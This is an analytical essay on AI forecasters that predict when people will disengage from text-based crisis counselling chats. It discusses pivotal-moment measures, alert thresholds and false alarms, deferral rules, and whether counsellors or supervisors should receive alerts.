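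The forecaster uses only the words of a conversation, and adding its pace might help too. In a 2026 conference poster, *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions*, Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues at Crisis Text Line report that slow response times and short messages from the person seeking help both predict disengagement. The other obvious improvement is a larger model. On the Reddit arguments, RoBERTa-large reached 68.6% and Gemma 2, some 25 times its size, reached only 71.0%. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and a current model might gain more.

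### When does the reply matter?

A forecast of 0.7 tells the counsellor that the person will probably leave. It doesn't tell them whether a different reply would change that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, for finding pivotal moments. It works like this each time the person seeking help sends a message:

1. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 10,000 Crisis Text Line conversations.
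2. The forecaster estimates the probability of disengagement after each of the ten.
3. The software calculates the variance of the ten probabilities, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

In symbols, the measure at message *k* is

PIV(*k*) = Var[P(disengagement | messages 1 to *k*, simulated reply)]

where the variance is taken across the simulated replies. The counsellor hasn't yet answered, so the software can calculate it in time for a warning.

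The table works through three invented cases, with five replies instead of ten to keep the sums short.

| Forecasts after five possible replies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.052 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.0002 |

In the first case, the distances from the mean are 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.26, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.052. That is 260 times the variance in the second case, although the average risk is the same. In the first case, the counsellor's choice of words could lower the chance of losing the person from 80% to 20%. In the third, the person is very likely to leave whichever of the five replies the counsellor chooses. An ordinary risk score would rank the third conversation as the most urgent, while the pivotal-moment measure would pick out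 the first.

The idea comes from economics, where Ely, Frankel and Kamenica defined suspense as the variance in what an observer will believe a moment from now. A chess position is suspenseful if the next move could decide the game.

The paper's examples, which the researchers paraphrased for privacy, show how much the measure differs from severity. "I'm not sure what to do anymore" scored high, while "I already tried everything, okay?" scored low, perhaps because the person had stopped looking for a way forward. "I've been planning to do this for at least a week" also scored low. If "this" meant suicide, the hotline would still need a risk alert to catch the message.

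Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Probabilities with a mean of 0.5 can have a variance as high as 0.25, but with a mean of 0.95 the variance can't exceed 0.0475. High scores will therefore tend to occur when the forecast is uncertain, and rarely when it already treats a bad outcome as nearly certain.

The measure also depends on the quality of the simulated replies. If nine of them lead to a forecast of 0.5 and the tenth is a blunder that raises it to 0.9, the variance is 0.0144, or 72 times that of the flat cases in the table. The moment would look pivotal only because the simulator produced a reply that no trained counsellor would send. The opposite error is harder to detect. If the one reply that could have kept the person in the conversation is unusual, the simulator may not produce it, and it will look as if the counsellor could have done nothing.

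### Do pivotal moments look pivotal to anyone else?

No one has labelled the true pivotal moments in a crisis conversation, so Nguyen and colleagues had to test their measure indirectly. They took 1,000 new conversations, half of which ended in disengagement, and compared the moments that scored in the top tenth with those in the bottom tenth.

Counsellors took longer to reply at the high-scoring moments, 102.0 seconds on average against 94.5. The difference is statistically significant, and the replies were no longer, so extra typing doesn't explain it. A simpler measure, based only on how varied the simulated replies were, showed no significant difference. That fits the reasoning behind the forecasting step, since a question like "What is your name?" can get any number of answers, but hardly any of them change how the conversation ends.

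This is the best evidence for the measure, because the forecaster had no access to response times. But reading time could also explain the slowdown. A long disclosure takes longer to read than "Yes I guess", one of the low-scoring messages, and the researchers compared the length of the replies, not of the messages that prompted them. Counsellors who slow down at these moments may already have noticed that the reply matters, in which case an alert would tell them nothing new. But the slowdown is only 8%, so many counsellors may be treating a pivotal message like any other, and an alert might help them.

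The second test looked at what happened after the counsellor's real reply. The researchers measured the improvement in the forecast from one message by the person to the next:

improvement = P(disengagement | messages 1 to *k*) − P(disengagement | messages 1 to *k* + 2)

If the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.4 across the counsellor's reply and the person's answer, the improvement is 0.2. These changes were much larger after high-scoring moments, and rises and falls were about equally common. However, the same forecaster was used both to identify the high-scoring moments, where simulated replies would move its forecast a lot, and to measure the changes after real replies. The result is good evidence that the simulated replies resemble real ones, but it can't show that the forecasts are right, because a forecaster that overreacted to certain topics would produce the same result.

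To check the measure, one of the researchers chose the more pivotal moment in each of 20 pairs. The choice matched the measure in 16 pairs, a result that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. However, these were the easiest cases, because each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring moments in a conversation, and the researcher had helped design the measure. Privacy rules prevented the team from showing the messages to outsiders.

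### Did the replies cause the endings?

In successful conversations, counsellors' replies at pivotal moments tended to improve the forecast, and the improvement grew as the moments became more pivotal. In conversations that ended in disengagement, the forecast tended to get worse at such moments. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't show that the replies caused these outcomes.

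They also argue that the analysis isn't circular, since the measure has no access to the real ending. That is true, but any forecaster that does better than chance would produce much the same pattern. Live betting odds on a football match drift towards the eventual winner and move most when the match is close, even if luck decides the result. Similarly, forecasts of a bad ending have to fall on average in conversations that end well and rise in the others, because the forecaster picks up information about the ending as the conversation goes on. The forecasts will move most where they were most open to change.

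The improvement score depends partly on the next message from the person seeking help, so it mixes the effect of the counsellor's reply with whatever the person was going to write anyway. Someone who has decided to go to bed may answer even an excellent reply with "ok". The forecast would then get worse, and the counsellor's reply would look like a mistake.

To test whether the alerts help, a hotline could run the software on every conversation, show the alert at only a random half of the pivotal moments, and compare how the conversations ended. The software identifies moments when a better reply might help, but without such a comparison the size of the benefit is unknown.

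### Rushing and stalling

An alert can accurately warn that the next reply matters, but the counsellor still has to decide what to write. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, an earlier study of the same service, suggests one way to make the advice more specific. Counsellors have to move the conversation forward, towards ways of coping, and also respond to what the person has already told them. The study introduced a way to measure which of the two a message does more.

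It relies on what usually comes before and after a phrase. Replies to questions containing "confided to anyone" are alike, since people name a friend or a sister, but many different messages can lead up to such a question. "Sounds frustrating" works the other way round. It nearly always follows a complaint, and almost anything can come after it. The researchers turned the messages on each side of a phrase into points in a mathematical space and measured how widely the points spread around their centre:

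orientation = spread of the messages before − spread of the replies after

A phrase scores above zero if it moves the conversation forward and below zero if it looks back. About two thirds of counsellors' phrases scored below zero.

Counsellors looked back more in conversations that people rated as helpful than in those rated as unhelpful. They also looked back less in longer conversations, possibly because people who feel unheard keep returning to the same concern. The very longest and very shortest conversations contained less forward movement, which suggests stalling in the longest ones. A difficult conversation could cause both a low rating and an unusual style, so the researchers repeated the comparison between counsellors instead of conversations and found the same pattern. It is still a correlation, and the ratings come from the quarter of people who answered the survey.

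The paper suggests that supervisors could use the measure to spot rushing or stalling in live conversations. An alert that reads "you may be rushing" would be easier to act on than a bare probability because it implies a remedy. But it would need exceptions, since a simple rushing alert could interrupt a counsellor for asking about suicide promptly. Counsellors carried out a risk assessment in about 30% of the conversations, and they were trained to begin it immediately if someone might be suicidal. Their opening messages in those conversations were, appropriately, more forward-oriented than usual.

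### Downturns, and which counsellors improve

Researchers from Cornell and Crisis Text Line have also used the disengagement forecaster for a longer-term purpose, predicting which counsellors would get better with experience. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, began by finding the point in each failed conversation where the forecast worsened most. If the counsellor sends message *k*, the degradation is

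RD(*k*) = P(disengagement | messages 1 to *k* + 1) − P(disengagement | messages 1 to *k* − 1)

Degradation is the improvement score with its sign reversed. If the forecast was 0.30 before the counsellor's reply and 0.65 after the person's answer to it, the degradation is 0.35. The downturn of a conversation that ended badly is the counsellor's reply with the highest degradation.

Software can identify a downturn only after the conversation ends, too late for an early warning, because it has to check that the conversation ended badly and that no later reply did more damage. A live system could still calculate each degradation one message late, which might leave the counsellor time to repair the damage.

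Introductions such as "my name is" came just before downturns most often, followed by statements such as "want to die". Many downturns therefore seem to happen near the start of a conversation. This could be because a poor opening reply does lasting harm, or because the forecaster's estimates swing most when they are based on only a few words.

To compare counsellors, the researchers had a language model rate the last six turns of every conversation from 1 to 5, with high scores for people who seemed calmer and supported. One of the researchers also judged which conversation had ended better in 50 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and agreed with the model in 47 of them.

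Judging by the scores, some counsellors seem to get consistently better endings than others. The researchers took each counsellor's early conversations, split them alternately into two sets of 25, and compared the average scores. The correlation between the two sets was 0.45, but it was close to zero when they paired sets from different counsellors. Crisis Text Line assigns people to counsellors at random, so counsellors can't raise their averages by choosing easier conversations. But they choose when to volunteer, and people who write at four in the morning may differ from those who write after school, which could account for some of the correlation.

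A correlation of 0.45 between averages of 25 conversations implies a much weaker link between single ones. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

*R* = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *R* is the correlation between averages of *n* conversations and *r* is the correlation between two single conversations with the same counsellor. With *R* = 0.45 and *n* = 25, *r* comes out at about 0.03. A counsellor's general tendency would then account for only around 3% of the variation in how individual conversations end. Most of the rest presumably comes from the person's situation, chance, errors in the scores, and the counsellor's own good and bad moments. This rough calculation doesn't put a ceiling on what alerts could do, because a counsellor who is good on average still sends some poor replies. It does suggest that making every counsellor as skilled as the best ones would leave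 many bad endings in place.

Counsellors don't reliably improve with experience alone. Among counsellors with at least 125 conversations, the researchers compared the first 50 with the latest 50. Scores rose on average, but 36% of counsellors showed no improvement. Some of them probably did improve slightly, since an average of 50 variable scores can hide a small gain. But the comparison included only counsellors who had stayed, for 20 months on average, and most volunteers never reach 125 conversations.

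The prediction task used 1,488 counsellors, half from the quarter who improved most and half from the quarter who improved least, matched on their early results. For each early downturn, the software found a similar moment in a later conversation. One language model summarised how the counsellor's replies had changed, and another used the summary to predict whether the counsellor would improve. For example, one counsellor who went on to improve initially answered a suicidal person by praising their bravery and asking for their name. Later, in a similar position, the counsellor offered support and asked what had happened recently. Another counsellor, who did not improve, had moved from warm reassurance to a string of questions.

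The system correctly classified 61.9% of counsellors from their early conversations alone, compared with 57.5% for the best simpler method, a difference of about 13 people in a test set of about 300. Its accuracy was only 65.1% even when it could compare early and late conversations, and so only had to recognise an improvement that had already happened. *Adapting from Downturns* presents this work as a demonstration that prediction is possible, not as a system ready for use. A hotline that gave extra supervision only to the counsellors it flagged would miss many who needed help. The test also left out the middle half of counsellors, who would be even harder to classify.

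In the study, the forecaster does seem to find moments that reveal something about a counsellor's skill. Before the final training step, summaries based on downturns identified improvement with 59.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for summaries based on random moments in failed conversations and 54.6% for those based on the sharpest drops in sentiment. The advantage is only a few percentage points, but this comparison is less circular than the one with trajectories because the label for improvement came from the conversation scores and not from the forecaster.

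### Is leaving early a bad sign?

All of this work treats disengagement as a failure. The best evidence for doing so comes from Open Up, a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. *Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes rules for detecting when someone has left without a clear ending. Applied to 34,821 sessions, the rules classified 43.5% as premature departures. People who left early found the session less helpful and reported less relief from distress.

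However, only 4.0% of those who left early (about 600 of 15,150) answered the survey, compared with 15.2% of those who stayed. The early leavers who answered may be unusually angry or unusually conscientious. The survey largely misses people who left feeling fine or in despair.

Messages are available for everyone, which avoids the survey problem. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label the mood of each message in 6,207 first-time sessions at Open Up. They divided each session into five equal parts and found that mood typically followed one of three patterns. It improved steadily in 19% of sessions, deteriorated in 18%, and dipped before recovering in the other 63%. Overall, 28.6% of people left early, and the odds of leaving early were nearly ten times as high in the deteriorating group as in the group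 that dipped and recovered.

Part of this association follows from the method. People who dip and recover usually reach their low point in the second or third part of the session. If they leave then, the transcript ends before the recovery and the session looks like a deterioration. The study therefore can't show whether people leave because they are getting worse or only appear to get worse because they left.

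Most people became more negative as they explained their problem, and then felt better. Software that raised an alert whenever someone's mood fell would therefore interrupt many conversations that were going normally. This is a good reason to forecast how a conversation will end instead of reacting to the latest message.

People sometimes stop replying for reasons unrelated to the counselling. *Case study 1*, from the British text line Shout, quotes a person whose conversation was closed after they had been away from their phone for about 20 minutes. They had assumed that both sides would reply when free, as friends do. Abrupt endings are among the most common complaints Shout receives. It responded by asking volunteers to explain the time limits at the start, which is free and needs no forecaster. Crisis Text Line's labelling rules would probably count a conversation closed this way as disengagement.

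Shout also found that some volunteers sent a list of links to get out of a difficult conversation. The person seeking help hadn't left, so a measure of disengagement could miss the failure. If a hotline judged its counsellors by how many people disengaged, it would reward them for closing conversations early, before people could leave.

Others leave because they have had enough help. There is little evidence on this from hotlines, but other services offer some parallels. *Analysis of the Emails From the Dutch Web-Based Intervention "Alcohol de Baas"* notes that people may quit an online alcohol programme because they dislike it, because they are in crisis, or because it has already worked. In *Novel Telehealth Adaptations for Evidence-Based Outpatient Suicide Treatment*, 22 patients left a programme for suicidal people without completing it, yet their average score for suicidal thoughts halved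 between their first and last ratings. The parallel is loose, because those patients attended over a longer period than a single chat and there was no comparison group, but it shows that people who leave early can still get better.

The freedom to leave may be part of the appeal of text lines. One young adult interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* liked being able to send "stop" at any time without the guilt they would feel about hanging up on someone. A counsellor who tried too hard to keep such a person talking could take away something they valued.

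*Adapting from Downturns* defends the measure on the grounds that a crisis conversation usually happens once. A therapist can repair a bad session the next week, but a hotline counsellor may never hear from the person again, and someone who leaves partway may still be at high risk. The authors accept that a dead phone battery looks the same in the data as dissatisfaction, but they expect such cases to be rare. The complaints to Shout suggest that interruptions may be more common than they expect.

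Other measures also have gaps. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* used people's answers to a follow-up question about whether they felt better, the same or worse. This is closer to a hotline's goal, but it again depends on who replies. Automated mood labels cover everyone, though not equally well. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, studied 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with people who identified as Black or African American. They warn that emotion labels are likely to be unreliable for African American Language. Their model labelled one message as hopeful because it mentioned an understanding son, although the writer was describing how alone they felt. A forecaster trained on text could make similar mistakes, and the published accuracy of 73% isn't broken down by group.

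Disengagement is probably a good enough measure for comparing large numbers of conversations, because people who leave when their phone dies or because they feel better should be spread fairly evenly across counsellors. It is much weaker evidence of harm in a single conversation, where what the person has already disclosed makes a large difference. The forecaster's training rules would give the same label to a silence after "thanks, that helps" and a silence after a description of a suicide plan, but only the second calls for an urgent response.

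## When should an alert appear, and who should see it?

Even when a forecast is good, whether the software should interrupt anyone depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alert. Kim and colleagues point out that existing forecasters for online arguments raise an alert whenever the forecast passes a fixed threshold, with no separate decision about whether to interrupt.

### The price of a fixed threshold

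Suppose 20 of 100 chats end in disengagement, and the Crisis Text Line forecaster has the sensitivity of 73% and false positive rate of 27% assumed earlier. It would raise an alert in 14.6 of those 20 chats and in 21.6 of the other 80, so about 22 of the 36 alerts would be false.

A supervisor would get alerts far more often than a counsellor. Nguyen and colleagues report in *Adapting from Downturns* that Crisis Text Line counsellors take three months on average to reach 50 conversations. At that pace, a counsellor would get about 18 alerts in three months, or fewer than two a week. If 20 counsellors each finished two chats an hour (also invented figures), their supervisor would receive about 14 alerts an hour, nearly 9 of them false.

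These counts assume that each chat raises at most one alert. In a sample of 100 Crisis Text Line chats that Gong and colleagues examined, the average length was 56 turns, including automated messages, so software that updates its forecast after every message has dozens of chances to raise a false alert. If each forecast had an independent 1% chance of raising one, a chat with 25 forecasts would have a 22% chance of at least one false alert, and a chat with 50 would have a 39% chance. Real forecasts are not independent, since each builds on the same messages as the last, but longer chats will still tend to set off more false alerts, including chats that a counsellor is handling patiently and well.

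Raising the threshold reduces both false and correct alerts. The table takes error rates that Kim and colleagues measured on Reddit arguments and applies them to 100 chats, 20 of which end in disengagement. A hotline's rates would differ, but it would face the same kind of trade-off.

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Failed chats missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
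| Low | 15 | 27 | 5 | 36% |
| Medium | 13 | 21 | 7 | 38% |
| High | 10 | 13 | 10 | 43% |

The high threshold halves the number of false alerts but also removes a third of the correct ones, and most alerts are still false. Within this range of thresholds, a hotline with a forecaster of this quality can choose how many alerts its staff get, but it can't do much to raise the share that are correct.

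Researchers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, as Tran and colleagues did. Half of their test conversations ended badly, so a missed failure and a false alert counted equally. A hotline has no particular reason to weight them equally. At Cerebral, where the concern was crises rather than people leaving a chat, clinicians and managers judged a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false alert.

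A forecaster trained on an even mix of good and bad endings will also overstate the risk on a live service, where most chats end well. If its forecasts were accurate for the even mix, a hotline could correct them with the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

live odds = forecast odds × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)]

A forecast of 0.8 has odds of 4. If 20% of chats end in disengagement, the live odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. By the same calculation, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 20%. A hotline that copied a threshold of 0.5 from a research paper would be interrupting counsellors about chats with a chance of disengagement as low as 20%. That might be a sensible policy, but the hotline should choose it deliberately.

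A service can also base the number of alerts on how many its staff can handle. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026), a proof of concept on 22 therapy sessions, describes software that would flag the 10–15% of sessions that need a supervisor's immediate attention. This limit makes the workload predictable. But if 20 chats in 100 are going to fail and the software can flag only 15, it would miss 5 even with perfect predictions.

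### Waiting for one more message

People seem better than software at avoiding false alarms. Kim and colleagues tested this with a forecasting game in which nine student volunteers read arguments from ChangeMyView one comment at a time. After each comment, they could either reveal the next one or predict that the argument would end in a personal attack. Each volunteer played a warm-up and then two rounds of ten arguments, half of which ended in an attack. Across all the volunteers, the two rounds covered 84 different arguments.

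In the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the arguments that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same sample. But they caught only 55.6% of the attacks, while the model caught 76% on the full test set. Overall accuracy was about the same. The sample was small. Nine people judged ten arguments each per round, and only about 45 of those stayed civil, so 15.6% is about seven false alarms, down from about eleven in the first round.

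The volunteers seem to have recognised when a tense moment was about to pass. The model's forecast fell with the next comment after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts. The volunteers weren't simply demanding stronger evidence, since the model's forecast averaged 0.61 when they predicted an attack, lower than the 0.72 at which the model raised its alerts.

Kim and colleagues then built a rule that imitates this:

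1. The forecaster estimates the probability of an attack after each comment. If the estimate is below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. If it is above the threshold, a second language model writes ten comments that might plausibly come next.
3. The forecaster makes a new estimate for each of the ten.
4. If at least eight of the ten bring the forecast back below the threshold, the software holds the alert and waits for the real next comment. Otherwise, it raises the alert at once.
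5. When the real comment arrives, the process starts again.

In one Wikipedia discussion, an editor deleted a colleague's section on Kepler's third law and said they hoped this wouldn't seem confrontational. The forecast rose above the threshold, but all ten simulated replies were calm, so the software didn't show an alert. The colleague conceded part of the point and the discussion stayed civil. The rule failed in a Reddit argument about religion. Nine of the ten simulated replies looked calm, but the real one was sarcastic, and the argument ended in an attack.

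The table shows the results on the full set of Reddit test arguments.

| Rule | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| Original threshold, with deferral | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Original threshold, with deferral at random | 30.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Higher threshold, no deferral | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

Deferring alerts removed about a fifth of the false alarms and a tenth of the correct alerts. Accuracy stayed the same because the test set was half civil and half hostile, so the false alarms avoided and the attacks missed cancelled out. Deferring at random did worse, which suggests that the simulated comments help identify when to wait.

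However, raising the threshold alone would have achieved most of the improvement. At the same false positive rate, the higher threshold caught only 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks than deferral. Kim and colleagues picked that threshold using the test data, so one chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse. Deferral did better at every setting they tried, but never by more than 2.5 points. On Wikipedia discussions, a fixed threshold beat deferral. That dataset excludes conversations with any rudeness before the final comment, so it contains few recoveries to anticipate.

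With these error rates and 20 failures in 100 chats, deferral would spare hotline staff about six false alerts but miss about 1.5 more failures, or roughly four false alerts avoided for each extra failure missed. Deferral would therefore improve on the original threshold only if a missed failure is less than four times as bad as a false alert.

### What waiting would cost on a hotline

Kim and colleagues tested deferral only on online arguments, and they say that using it to forecast disengagement would need careful adaptation and validation. One obstacle is that deferral means waiting for the next message, which usually comes in an argument but may never come when someone is about to abandon a chat. A hotline's version would therefore also need a timer.

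Waiting for a new forecast before showing an alert could also make the alert too late for the reply it was meant to improve. If the forecast rises after a message from the person seeking help, the counsellor writes the next message, and the software makes a new forecast only after that message has been sent.

The deferral rule and the pivotal-moment measure both use ten simulated replies, but they can disagree. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, eight replies would lead to a forecast of 0.3, and two would lead to 0.8. The deferral rule would hold the alert because eight of the ten forecasts are below the threshold. The pivotal-moment measure would probably flag the moment, because the variance is 0.04, not far below the 0.052 in the earlier example. An experienced counsellor doesn't need the alert, because they will probably write one of the eight good replies, but a new volunteer may need it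 to avoid writing one of the other two.

A hotline could allow for this by using a lower threshold for new counsellors. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* does something similar by including the therapist's experience in its formula for urgency. A high-risk client needs more of a supervisor's attention when the therapist is a first-year trainee than when the therapist has practised for 20 years.

On Reddit, deferral barely shortened the warning. Alerts came an average of 3.8 comments before the attack, compared with 3.9 without deferral. But these averages exclude attacks that the software missed, including any it missed because of deferral, so they understate the downside of waiting.

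Four messages would give a counsellor little time. If the two sides take turns, only two of those messages are the counsellor's. Crisis Text Line counsellors took about 100 seconds to reply at the moments that Nguyen and colleagues compared. In *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues report that counsellors on the Dutch suicide prevention line 113 took 47 seconds on average in ordinary chats. Within that time, the counsellor would have to read the person's message, notice the alert, work out what was wrong and write something better.

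According to a case study by Best Practice AI, Crisis Text Line once expected a longer lead, with machine learning detecting suicide risk 5 to 10 minutes faster than a counsellor. The case study reports no test of this forecast. Suicide risk may also show in the text earlier than a person's wish to leave the conversation.

Of the models Tran and colleagues compared, CRAFT, an older neural network, gave the earliest warnings but was the least accurate. It raised its alerts 4.7 comments ahead on average and gave a false alarm in 55.5% of the arguments that stayed civil. The training method may limit how early any of these models can warn. They learn from conversations that stop just before the ending, which, Kim and colleagues point out, biases them towards trouble that has already started. The Crisis Text Line forecaster also learned from nearly complete conversations, so it may have the same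 weakness.

Software could instead wait until the counsellor has drafted a reply. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, a study of chats from a suicide prevention helpline, proposes giving counsellors feedback on a message before they send it, such as a prompt to turn a closed question into an open one. A forecaster could then assess the actual draft instead of ten hypothetical replies and raise no alert when the draft was fine, which might avoid many unnecessary alerts. But each alert would delay a reply, and a counsellor who has just finished writing may be reluctant to start again. The study calls for more research on the effects of such tools and how counsellors receive them.

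### Should the counsellor or the supervisor get the alert?

There is little evidence from hotlines on who should receive an alert or what it should look like. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* is a plan for a broader review of how crisis lines use AI. No hotline seems to have published a trial comparing different recipients, displays or wordings, so most of the case for each option rests on how hotlines work and on tools from related fields.

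The counsellor is the obvious person to warn about the next reply. They have read the whole conversation and are about to write, so no handover is needed. They may also have information the software lacks, for instance that the person has gone to let the dog out.

Supervisors have more experience than counsellors. Crisis Text Line's job advertisement *Crisis Counselor Supervisor (Full-Time)* asks for at least three years of professional crisis work, in addition to any volunteering. An alert could help a supervisor decide which of many open conversations to read first, without adding anything to the counsellor's screen.

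A supervisor who is alerted during a conversation first has to read what has been said. Halfway through an average Crisis Text Line conversation, the two sides have written about 330 words. Reading that takes about 80 seconds at 250 words a minute, and by then the counsellor may be ready to send the next reply. A supervisor can therefore help more with a problem that lasts for several messages than with a single important reply.

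Not every hotline has a supervisor watching chats as they happen. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) requires centres to make a supervisor available at all hours to counsellors who need help with someone at imminent risk, but a centre can meet this requirement without live monitoring. Such a centre would need extra staff before supervisor alerts could work. The staff might be worth having anyway, since Fichter found that counsellors felt much better supported when a supervisor was available.

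It therefore makes sense to send different alerts to different people. A sign of imminent danger should go to both the counsellor, who has to ask about it, and the supervisor, who may have to call for help. A warning that the conversation is faltering could go to the counsellor first, and to the supervisor only if the forecast stays high after another exchange. The supervisor would then get fewer than the current 14 alerts an hour, although the remaining warnings would arrive later.

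Crisis Text Line appears to be sending information to both counsellors and supervisors. Databricks' *Scaling Human Connection with Real-Time AI Conversation Monitoring*, the listing for a conference talk by the service's lead data scientist, describes language models that show risk signals and quality measures from live conversations and are meant to help both groups. The listing includes no error rates and no information on whether conversations went better.

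An alert can also come after the conversation, when a clinician has time to read all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a language model checks each completed transcript from a mental health chatbot, and a clinician assesses how serious the risk is. On a hotline, an alert like this could prompt a follow-up message to someone who left after describing a suicide plan, but it would come too late to change how the counsellor handled the chat.

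### A pop-up or a quiet marker?

An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they respond. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching app, used between therapy sessions, that goes further. When its monitoring system detects signs of serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, the app pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the person's therapist. A pause is reasonable there because it hands the person over from software to a human. On a hotline, the person is already talking to a human, and a pause would leave them waiting for a reply.

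An alert could still interrupt the counsellor without stopping the chat, by appearing in a box that the counsellor has to close before typing. A counsellor with three conversations open is unlikely to miss the box, but it takes attention away from all three, and the counsellor may be in the middle of a sentence to somebody else. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* notes that many counsellors already spend considerable time taking and checking notes while trying to support the person they are talking to, which adds to their mental load.

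Counsellors seem to prefer AI tools that stay out of the way until they are needed. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) describes a tool for email counselling that its developers designed with practitioners. The conversation stays on the left of the screen, and the counsellor can open AI panels on the right, one at a time. The practitioners thought AI tools should never intrude on the work. This is easier to arrange for email, where nobody is waiting for an answer within the next minute.

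The 113 trial is the best hotline evidence on a passive design, where counsellors have to open the tool themselves, although it tested suggested replies rather than alerts. Counsellors requested suggestions 152 times, excluding greetings and goodbyes, but only 64 of those requests came at a useful moment. In many of the others, the counsellor had already answered. Salmi and colleagues suspect that some counsellors were testing a tool they didn't yet trust, and suggest that it could instead prompt counsellors automatically after a period of inactivity.

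Passive alerts have a serious weakness, because an early warning doesn't help if the counsellor sees it too late. The risk is greatest when the counsellor has to click to see the alert. A chat window that changes colour is also passive, but the counsellor can see it without doing anything. The direct comparison of interruptive and passive suicide-risk alerts comes from clinics, not hotlines. Until someone repeats it on a hotline, the cautious choice is to interrupt counsellors only for signs of immediate danger and use passive alerts for everything else, since frequent interruptions could teach them to dismiss alerts unread.

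### A score, a reason or a suggested reply?

A score is quick to read and easy to sort by, so it suits a supervisor with a long list of chats. It tells a counsellor very little. It can also mislead, since "80% likely to leave" might really mean 50% once the hotline has corrected for its own mix of endings. Words such as "higher than usual" would be more honest than a percentage that nobody has checked on live chats. (ConvoWizard, the writing aid for online discussions, adds a second judgement to its forecast, on whether the user's draft would raise or lower the tension.)

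If an alert gives a reason, the counsellor has something to check. ProtoCall's *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* describes a project to train software on suicide assessment. The software would identify a missed opportunity if a caller hinted that they sometimes wish they would never wake up and the counsellor didn't follow up. The project's main aim is to give counsellors feedback on their skills, but the same observation could be very useful during a chat. An alert that pointed to the caller's words would take seconds to verify, and the counsellor would know what to ask about.

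For the same purpose, *CAIA in Practice* links each statement in its case notes to the passage in the client's message that supports it. The Crisis Text Line forecaster can't do this because it produces only a probability. A hotline could use a separate language model to explain the forecast, but the explanation would be a guess at what produced the forecast, and it might sound convincing even when the forecast was wrong. Quoting the relevant message is safer because the counsellor can judge the quotation without trusting the software.

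A suggested reply helps with the step that looked weakest, which is knowing what to write instead. In an earlier study, counsellors told Salmi that replies take longer to write as a chat gets harder, and that this can lead to writer's block. A warning without a suggestion might make the block worse, because a stuck counsellor would then also know that the next message is especially important.

On the other hand, a suggestion is one more thing to read, and the counsellor may send it without thinking. The 113 tool was designed to prevent this. It showed replies from earlier chats that people had rated well, along with the three messages before each reply, and disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would use their own words. Showing suggestions is the only design choice in this group that a hotline has tried in a randomised trial, but the trial compared having the tool with not having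 it, so it can't show whether adding a suggestion makes a warning work better.

Some counsellors already look for suggestions elsewhere. In *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who used ChatGPT to find ways of responding to particular crises. One described pasting in excerpts from real conversations. Neville objects that the people seeking help haven't agreed to this, and that it exposes private messages to an outside company. A hotline that provides no suggestions can't assume its counsellors are working without them. An approved tool could keep the messages on the hotline's own servers, although the problem of consent would remain.

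A short pointer, such as "They mentioned pills four messages ago", may be a good compromise for an early warning because it directs the counsellor to a specific problem and lets them word the reply. When a conversation is merely faltering, the software could suggest a few replies if the counsellor asks.

### Who keeps the record?

Every alert can leave a record of when it appeared, who saw it and what they did next. A hotline needs these records to calculate its own false positive rate and to check whether counsellors see the alerts in time. They would also help supervisors and counsellors review difficult conversations together.

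Managers could use the same records to judge individual counsellors. Some crisis centres already use AI to monitor staff on a large scale. *Strengthening Frontline Support*, a webinar advertisement from Lyssn, which sells such software, describes supervisors at a crisis call centre using it to check every call against suicide prevention protocols. *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* reports a fear that AI could be used to point out trainees' weaknesses, and says services should decide who owns the data, who may see it and when to delete it.

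The number of alerts a counsellor ignores would be a particularly bad measure of their performance. In the example at the start of this section, a counsellor who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 22 out of 36. If a manager mistook those dismissals for carelessness and penalised them, counsellors would soon learn to act on every alert, including the false ones.

Experience with other performance measures suggests that openness helps. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) describes interviews with 7 managers and 21 counsellors at crisis hotlines in Missouri. Transparent management helped keep morale up as new measures came in. Counsellors still sometimes went over the recommended call length or adapted a safety plan when the standard approach didn't suit the caller, and they would need the same freedom to overrule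 an alert.

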